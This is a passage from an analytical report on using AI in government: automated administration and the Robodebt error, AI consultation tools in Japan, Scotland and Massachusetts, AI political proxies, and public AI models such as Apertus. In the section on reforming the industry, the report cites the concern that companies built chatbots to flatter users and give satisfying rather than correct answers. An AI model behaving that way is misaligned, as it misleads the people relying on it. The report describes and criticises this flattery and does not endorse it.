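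Endicott and Yeung base their argument on two principles. The state must treat people as able to decide and act for themselves, and it must act through officials and institutions that can show their reasons. If a machine issues the directives, the state's only real decision is to make people obey them, whatever they are. Endicott and Yeung would still allow such directives in parts of government that don't need general rules or human judgment.

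Endicott and Yeung's objection applies better to microdirectives than to the reckless-driving law. A single model that judges all drivers the same way is arguably a general rule, and it leaves people to decide for themselves how to drive. But no official could give the reasons for its verdicts. Endicott and Yeung also want a society's central rules to be clear, open and stable. The model would be neither clear nor open, and each retraining would make it less stable. Retraining would also keep the law current, so the more the law closed the pacing gap, the less it would fit their idea of the rule of law. The word "reckless" is hardly clear today either, but a judge who applies it has to explain why, and a higher court can reject the explanation.

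### Faster decisions and wider enforcement

AI is much easier to justify in routine administration. Benefit claims often pile up because there aren't enough people to work out who is eligible. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders singles out routine decisions that take months even though a large share of applicants are eventually approved. Some agencies have started with smaller tasks than deciding applications. By the end of Youngkin's term, at least two Virginia agencies were testing AI that checks whether permit applications are complete.

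Virginia's experience with permits also supports Sanders's view that the law should require shorter waits without requiring AI. The state built a public dashboard that shows applicants where their permit is and which office is holding it up. Five of the agencies listed there have cut their processing times by at least 20%, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, which credits much of the improvement to the dashboard.

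Automation also makes it easier to change how an agency treats people. Sanders told Big Think that the layers of officials who have to carry out a new policy slow it down, which has helped protect the United States from authoritarian impulses. If AI makes the decisions, a leader can change them more directly, with fewer officials to go through.

In December 2025, Schneier and Sanders criticized a program in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They say it financially rewards companies that use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" care before patients receive it. Critics have called this a bounty on denying care. The harm Schneier and Sanders fear comes from rewarding denials, and faster denials make it worse. They point out that the government could use the same technology to approve necessary care as quickly as possible.

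The camera inspections that Schneier imagines would save governments time and money, but they wouldn't make a government willing to enforce a rule. He says that Congress has chosen to underfund the Internal Revenue Service, and that technology can't solve that kind of problem.

Cheap inspection also produces many false accusations, even when the system is accurate. Suppose AI reviews a million video clips from warehouses, and 1,000 show a real violation. If the system catches every violation and wrongly flags 1% of the other clips, it will report 1,000 real violations and 9,990 false ones. About ten out of eleven accusations would be wrong. People would have to check the flagged clips, and the accused would need a court that doesn't assume the computer is right.

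None of this updates the law, and it can make an outdated law more harmful. A bad rule may affect few people while it is rarely enforced. If employers and prosecutors had been able to monitor every office computer before *Van Buren*, the old reading of "exceeding authorized access" might have threatened millions of workers instead of a handful of defendants.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly sent hundreds of thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It didn't need advanced AI to do this, because its central error was a simple calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, the system treated them as earning $1,000 every two weeks all year and calculated that they owed money. A caseworker might make the same mistake with one file, but the program repeated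 it for everyone whose income was uneven.

Schneier and Sanders discuss Robodebt in their book, but still argue that AI should be compared with the existing bureaucracy, which is often opaque, biased or wrong, rather than with an ideal one. They want agencies that use AI to be transparent and accountable, and to offer a robust way to appeal. Comparing AI with the existing bureaucracy is fair, but average error rates aren't enough to do it. Caseworkers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a program makes the same one every time. An AI system could be more accurate than the staff it replaces and still cause a much larger failure, so the comparison should include how bad the worst failure could be and how soon anyone would notice it.

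Diab finds Schneier and Sanders more plausible on administration than on lawmaking, but thinks they don't fully answer the concern about legitimacy, which is that people may lose confidence in decisions based on probabilities from an opaque system, even if they can appeal. That concern seems strongest for refusals, penalties and debts, where people most want a reason. It is much weaker for approvals, since few people will demand an explanation for a benefit they've received, and this is another reason to let AI approve claims but never refuse them.

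## Using AI for citizen participation, and who should control it

Besides voting, citizens send governments comments, testimony and survey answers, and officials rarely have time to read them all. AI can do much of the sorting. In The Renovator's *AI Supports Legislation By the People, For the People*, Matt Victor, who founded MAPLE with Sanders, calls this "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting. It could change whose views the law reflects, though it doesn't by itself speed up lawmaking.

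### From comments to a summary

Suppose, as an invented example, that a city receives 5,000 comments on a plan to close a street to cars. The work has five steps:

1. Collecting: people type comments, or an AI interviewer asks follow-up questions until they have explained their reasons.
2. Removing duplicates: if 3,000 comments are copies of one form letter, software keeps a single copy and records the count.
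3. Grouping: a model puts comments about the same point together, such as noise, deliveries or parking.
4. Summarizing: the model describes each large group, ideally with links to the original comments.
5. Reporting back: the city tells people what it heard and what it changed.

Minority views can disappear at almost any step. People who dislike chatbots may never comment. If a resident adds a sentence about wheelchair access to a form letter, a program that looks for near-copies may discard it with the rest. If twelve disabled residents need to park at their doctor's door, the model may group them with 600 drivers who want convenient parking, and the summary will then give only the drivers' view. Eubanks argues that statistical models work best for people near the average and badly for unusual cases. An official can reduce the risk by reading every comment in the smallest groups, but this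 uses up some of the time that AI saved.

### Japan, Scotland and Massachusetts

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth out of 56 candidates. During the campaign, an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions in a 17-day livestream. In July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, as head of a new party, Team Mirai. The party won 11 lower-house seats in February 2026, with nearly four million votes, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026).

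Team Mirai's AI interviewer questions people on one topic at a time and presses them for reasons. Schneier and Sanders (2026) reported in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the party's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews by December 7, 2025, totaling about 5,000 hours. The average is about 37 minutes, but they say most of the conversations are short, so long sessions, or perhaps windows that people left open, must account for much of the total.

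Nearly a third of the time was spent on a bill to shrink the Diet. In one 40-minute session, the interviewer asked what the respondent would think if only the seats filled by proportional representation changed. The respondent dismissed the details and insisted that the Diet had to show it could reform itself. AI condensed more than 36,000 messages about the bill into 13 findings, with dozens of citations to individual views. That is about 2,800 messages per finding, so the findings could easily omit a point that only a few people made.

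Another tool, a chatbot called Idobata, turns a conversation into a proposed change to the party's manifesto. Version 1.0 of the manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, and the party accepted 348. The chatbot produced 98% of the suggestions but only 190 of the accepted ones. The party therefore accepted about 2% of the suggestions made through the chatbot and roughly 80% of the 200 or so others. Many of those others may have been technical fixes or come from people who already knew the party well.

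When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for an example of a meaningful policy change, he chose a July 2024 suggestion that the government pay for pregnant women to be vaccinated against RSV, a respiratory virus. He added it to his platform after one day. It became national policy nineteen months later, but Anno lost the 2024 race, and Schneier and Sanders don't say that his platform had any influence. The suggestion also seems to predate the chatbot.

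In the 2026 campaign, the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions, and still opposed the sales tax cut that the major parties promised. It proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead. Public suggestions may have shaped these alternatives, but Schneier on Security doesn't identify any that did.

Anno decides which suggestions to accept. He doesn't count them as votes, because he knows the people who use his tools aren't a representative sample. The participation figures come from him and his party, through two writers who are openly enthusiastic about his work. Researchers at Waseda University independently rated Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto the best of any party's, partly for civic participation, but they didn't assess the tools' effect on policy.

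Comhairle, a Scottish platform, does more to make people respond to each other. The company CrownShy built it with money from the Scottish government, which gets a permanent license. Schneier and Sanders describe one chatbot that answers participants' questions from approved material and a second that interviews participants after they have seen other people's views. The second chatbot turns each person's answers into short claims, which that person can change, delete or approve. Approved claims go to other participants for a response. Reviewing the claims first lets people catch a distortion before it reaches the summary.

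The largest use that Schneier and Sanders describe is a housing consultation of more than 1,000 residents in South Staffordshire, England, which began in April 2026. The think tank Demos worked on it with CrownShy, and Google's charitable arm paid for it. According to South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*, open surveys alternate with discussions in a smaller representative group, which should help with the sampling problem that worries Anno. Developers, landowners and lobby groups have a separate survey.

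Residents can influence where new homes go, but not the total of about 12,000 by 2045, which national policy requires. The council promised to show how residents' ideas shape its plan, but it made that promise before the last phase, when it had no results to report. The account of an earlier use, at a gathering of more than 400 rural leaders and officials in October 2025, comes from CrownShy itself. In *Capturing the outputs!*, Lin expects the results to inform future policy.

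MAPLE, Sanders's project, uses AI to summarize Massachusetts bills for residents and residents' testimony for legislators. In 2026 it added ballot questions. Hypha's *Transparency on the ballot* (2026) explains that volunteers have to enter each question by hand because the state doesn't publish them in a form that software can easily read. MAPLE separates testimony for legislators from "Perspectives", which people write to persuade other voters. A sample panel shows six perspectives on one question, few enough to read without an AI summary.

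Neither Hypha nor The Renovator gives a total number of users or names a law that MAPLE changed. Both are friendly sources, since Hypha built the ballot feature and The Renovator publishes Schneier and Sanders's essays.

Massachusetts is a hard place to test such a tool. When MAPLE launched, CommonWealth Beacon described the legislature as one of the least transparent in the country. In November 2026, voters approved a law to widen access to public records, a subject that MAPLE had listed among its ballot questions. Adame and Reilly (2026) report in *Voters overwhelmingly want transparency from the legislature* that when reporters asked whether the state Senate would implement the law as written, Senate President Karen Spilka said there were details to work out. The vote had already made voters' views clear, so a better summary of them would not have settled what the Senate did next.

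### Political proxies and ballot initiatives

Consultation leaves decisions to politicians. A political proxy, an AI system that learns a person's political views and then advises them or speaks or votes on their behalf, could take some of those decisions away from politicians. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an excerpt from their book, first describes a proxy that gives advice. It would learn from a person's voting history and conversations, then recommend donations, candidates and positions on ballot questions. On a new question, it would predict the person's answer and ask them only when its confidence in the prediction was low. The person could correct wrong predictions, which would improve the proxy and show how far to trust it.

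Much more speculatively, people could authorize the proxy to vote for them, and millions of proxies might one day debate and pass laws together. Schneier and Sanders also imagine proxies for children, animals and future generations, most of whom could not correct a proxy's mistakes about what they want.

Even rare mistakes could decide a vote if they all favored the same side. Suppose 51% of voters support a measure, and their proxies, all built on one company's model, misread 3% of those supporters as opponents. The measure would then get about 49.5% of the vote and fail. Schneier and Sanders accept that proxies won't work if they favor the views of the company that built them, or if people have to worry about hacking.

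Schneier and Sanders say the most foundational danger is that people may lose the ability to govern themselves if AI proxies argue on their behalf, because people form political views by learning, discussing and arguing. Someone who keeps hearing an AI's version of their opinions might also come to believe it, which could push people toward extremes. They suggest that society might let AI help people deliberate and reach consensus "but nothing more."

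AI that only advises voters could still change direct democracy a great deal. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items and more frequent votes. CBS News' *Is the Massachusetts ballot question system broken?* reports that the state had nine ballot questions in 2026. At ten minutes per question, a voter would need an hour and a half for nine questions and more than 33 hours for 200. With that many questions, most people would probably just follow the AI's advice, so there would be little difference between the AI advising them and voting for them.

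Proxies come closest to a promise of faster law among Schneier and Sanders's ideas for citizens. Supporters of a failed initiative may now wait years to try again, whereas proxies could answer at any time and choose among many versions of a proposal. Schneier and Sanders say that government could then "get more done." They also hope that better representation would make policies more stable, a separate benefit from speed. They don't say that proxies would close the pacing gap.

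David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, is more worried about initiatives becoming easy to launch. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that AI makes them cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting, helping to gather signatures and tailoring appeals to each voter. His earlier research found that citizens' initiatives can work as "safety valves", but he fears that AI will make them a source of instability.

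Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly financed AI campaign drafts an initiative for mass deportation. It collects the signatures in days instead of years and fills online forums with posts from invented citizens. The measure passes with 58% of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis.

This is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. But the effort of collecting signatures shows that an initiative has committed supporters, much as the expense of a lawsuit shows that a plaintiff is serious. A government could require more signatures, though AI would make those easier to collect too. Altman wants AI to support public deliberation instead, with watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits.

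### Whether democracy only collects preferences

Besides objecting to proxies, Eubanks thinks it is wrong to treat democracy as an information system. People form their preferences in the course of politics, so a system that only collects those preferences leaves out part of democracy. The officials who deal with the public also often reshape a policy as they apply it, so carrying out a decision isn't a neutral last step. Eubanks says that Schneier and Sanders overlook aims such as preventing tyranny, protecting minority rights and developing people's abilities. She also reads them as assuming that disagreements would disappear if everyone had good information, even though some interests conflict.

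Schneier and Sanders write that nobody can open a brain to see how it reached a decision, whereas people can study an AI's biases and, at least in theory, correct them. Eubanks answers that people can understand and change human biases too. Norms about race, gender, smoking and seat belts have shifted, sometimes quickly. She thinks that fitting government to what AI does well undervalues the slow, difficult work behind such changes, and that this is dangerous while democracies are weakening around the world.

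Diab similarly argues that a long public debate or a bitter constitutional lawsuit, though inefficient, is often a sign of a thriving democracy. Institutions process information, but they also give people somewhere to disagree productively and deal with one another as political equals.

Schneier and Sanders don't appear to have answered Eubanks directly, but they had already conceded much of her argument. They published their warning about proxies four weeks before her review, and it rests on the same view of how people form preferences. They defend proxies on the grounds that citizens already leave most decisions to institutions they can't follow. Most parents, for instance, care about their children's education but don't have time to read the texts that schools assign. That is true, but it is a better argument for delegating minor decisions than for delegating votes.

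The objection is very strong against a proxy that votes without asking the person it represents, because nothing in the process gives that person a reason to reconsider. It is weaker against consultation tools, and how much weaker depends on their design. Team Mirai's interviewer makes people explain and test their reasons. Schneier on Security calls this deliberative, but that seems too generous, since no other citizen takes part in the conversation. Comhairle does better because participants see other people's views before they state their own. Schneier and Sanders don't report how many participants in either project changed their minds, which would be the most useful evidence.

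Diab's point isn't a decisive argument against these tools either. Nobody learns much from sorting 3,000 copies of a letter, so a city loses little by automating that. AI can also add useful friction as well as remove useless friction, because a good interview takes longer than ticking a box. The danger comes when officials treat the AI's summary as the end of the debate.

### Reforming the industry and building public AI

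Whoever builds the interviewer or the proxy can influence what legislators hear. Team Mirai publishes its software for anyone to use, but its programmers rely heavily on Claude Code, a commercial product. Schneier (2026) points out in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* that companies have chosen to make chatbots flatter people and give satisfying answers rather than correct ones. A proxy built that way would rarely tell its owner that a political opinion was based on a mistake.

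The book proposes four responses to concentrated power. People should resist authoritarian and unethical uses of AI, such as facial recognition in policing. Governments that use AI should use it responsibly, by weighing its social effects and staying accountable for the results. Society should reform the AI industry. And social movements should renovate democracy by pushing to fix old problems that AI makes worse.

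Schneier and Sanders say the most about reforming the industry in *How to build AI for democracy*. They want penalties large enough to deter companies from breaking the law, and funding to enforce those penalties. They also want governments to stop buying from vendors that ignore principles of trustworthy AI. Schneier lists further remedies, including making AI companies liable for harm, breaking up monopolies, and taxing the industry for the costs it imposes on others.

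Most of this needs ordinary legislation, and none of it depends on using AI to write or pass laws faster. Schneier and Sanders admit that Congress looks too gridlocked to pass meaningful AI laws, and Schneier expects very little to happen while money controls politics. Their program for AI therefore faces the same bottleneck they describe in lawmaking generally.

Under a public AI approach, governments would build AI as well as regulate it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders define public AI as models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). They prefer it to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national fund that would take 50% of AI companies' stock.

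Switzerland has gone further than most countries in developing public AI. In September 2025, a group made up largely of researchers from public institutions released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and use. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put the cost of computation at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers focused on the project for six months, and about 80 others contributed. They trained the model using hydropower and removed more than 2.5 million documents from the training data because their owners had opted out of AI training.

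The researchers also wrote a charter of eleven articles, based on Swiss traditions such as direct democracy and privacy. They put controversial questions to Apertus, used another AI model to score how well each answer followed the charter, and trained Apertus to give answers that scored well. In a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97%. The survey was much smaller than South Staffordshire's housing consultation, and residents were responding to principles the researchers had already drafted.

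Swiss voters have little direct control over Apertus. The scientists deliberately kept the project largely independent of political institutions, and Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that it lacks the oversight people may expect of a public water or electricity company. This independence makes it harder for a government to tune the model in its own favor, but it also means that Apertus is public more in its funding and staff than in its decision-making.

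Apertus was also well behind commercial models from the start. Its results were close to those of the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, when the best commercial models scored above 92%, and commercial models have improved a great deal since then. A model like Apertus may be good enough to group and summarize comments, but a legislator who used it to search a bill for microlegislation would be at a disadvantage against a lobbyist with the latest commercial system.

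Singapore's experience suggests the gap is hard to close. Its public SEA-LION models began as small systems trained from scratch, but recent versions mostly adapt models from Google and Alibaba. Singapore plans to base an upcoming version on Switzerland's Apertus, so countries may be able to share the cost. Current AI, a partnership that is mobilizing $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative, has also built an experimental chatbot on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

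Schneier and Sanders admit that people may not trust their own government to control AI. That worry is especially serious for consultation, where a government could run the model that summarizes complaints about it. They reply that voters have more say over a democratic government than over a company, and they want public AI to compete with corporate AI rather than replace it. If the government also published the original comments, as Team Mirai publishes its interviews, a newspaper or an opposition party could summarize them with a different model and compare the results.

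<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section leaves out the November 2026 three-part plan. The research note on that page says a tool refused the Guardian original as "not to be used" and asks for a check on whether this covers the repost before anyone cites it. I could not make that check. The first section of the report already cites the same essay. -->
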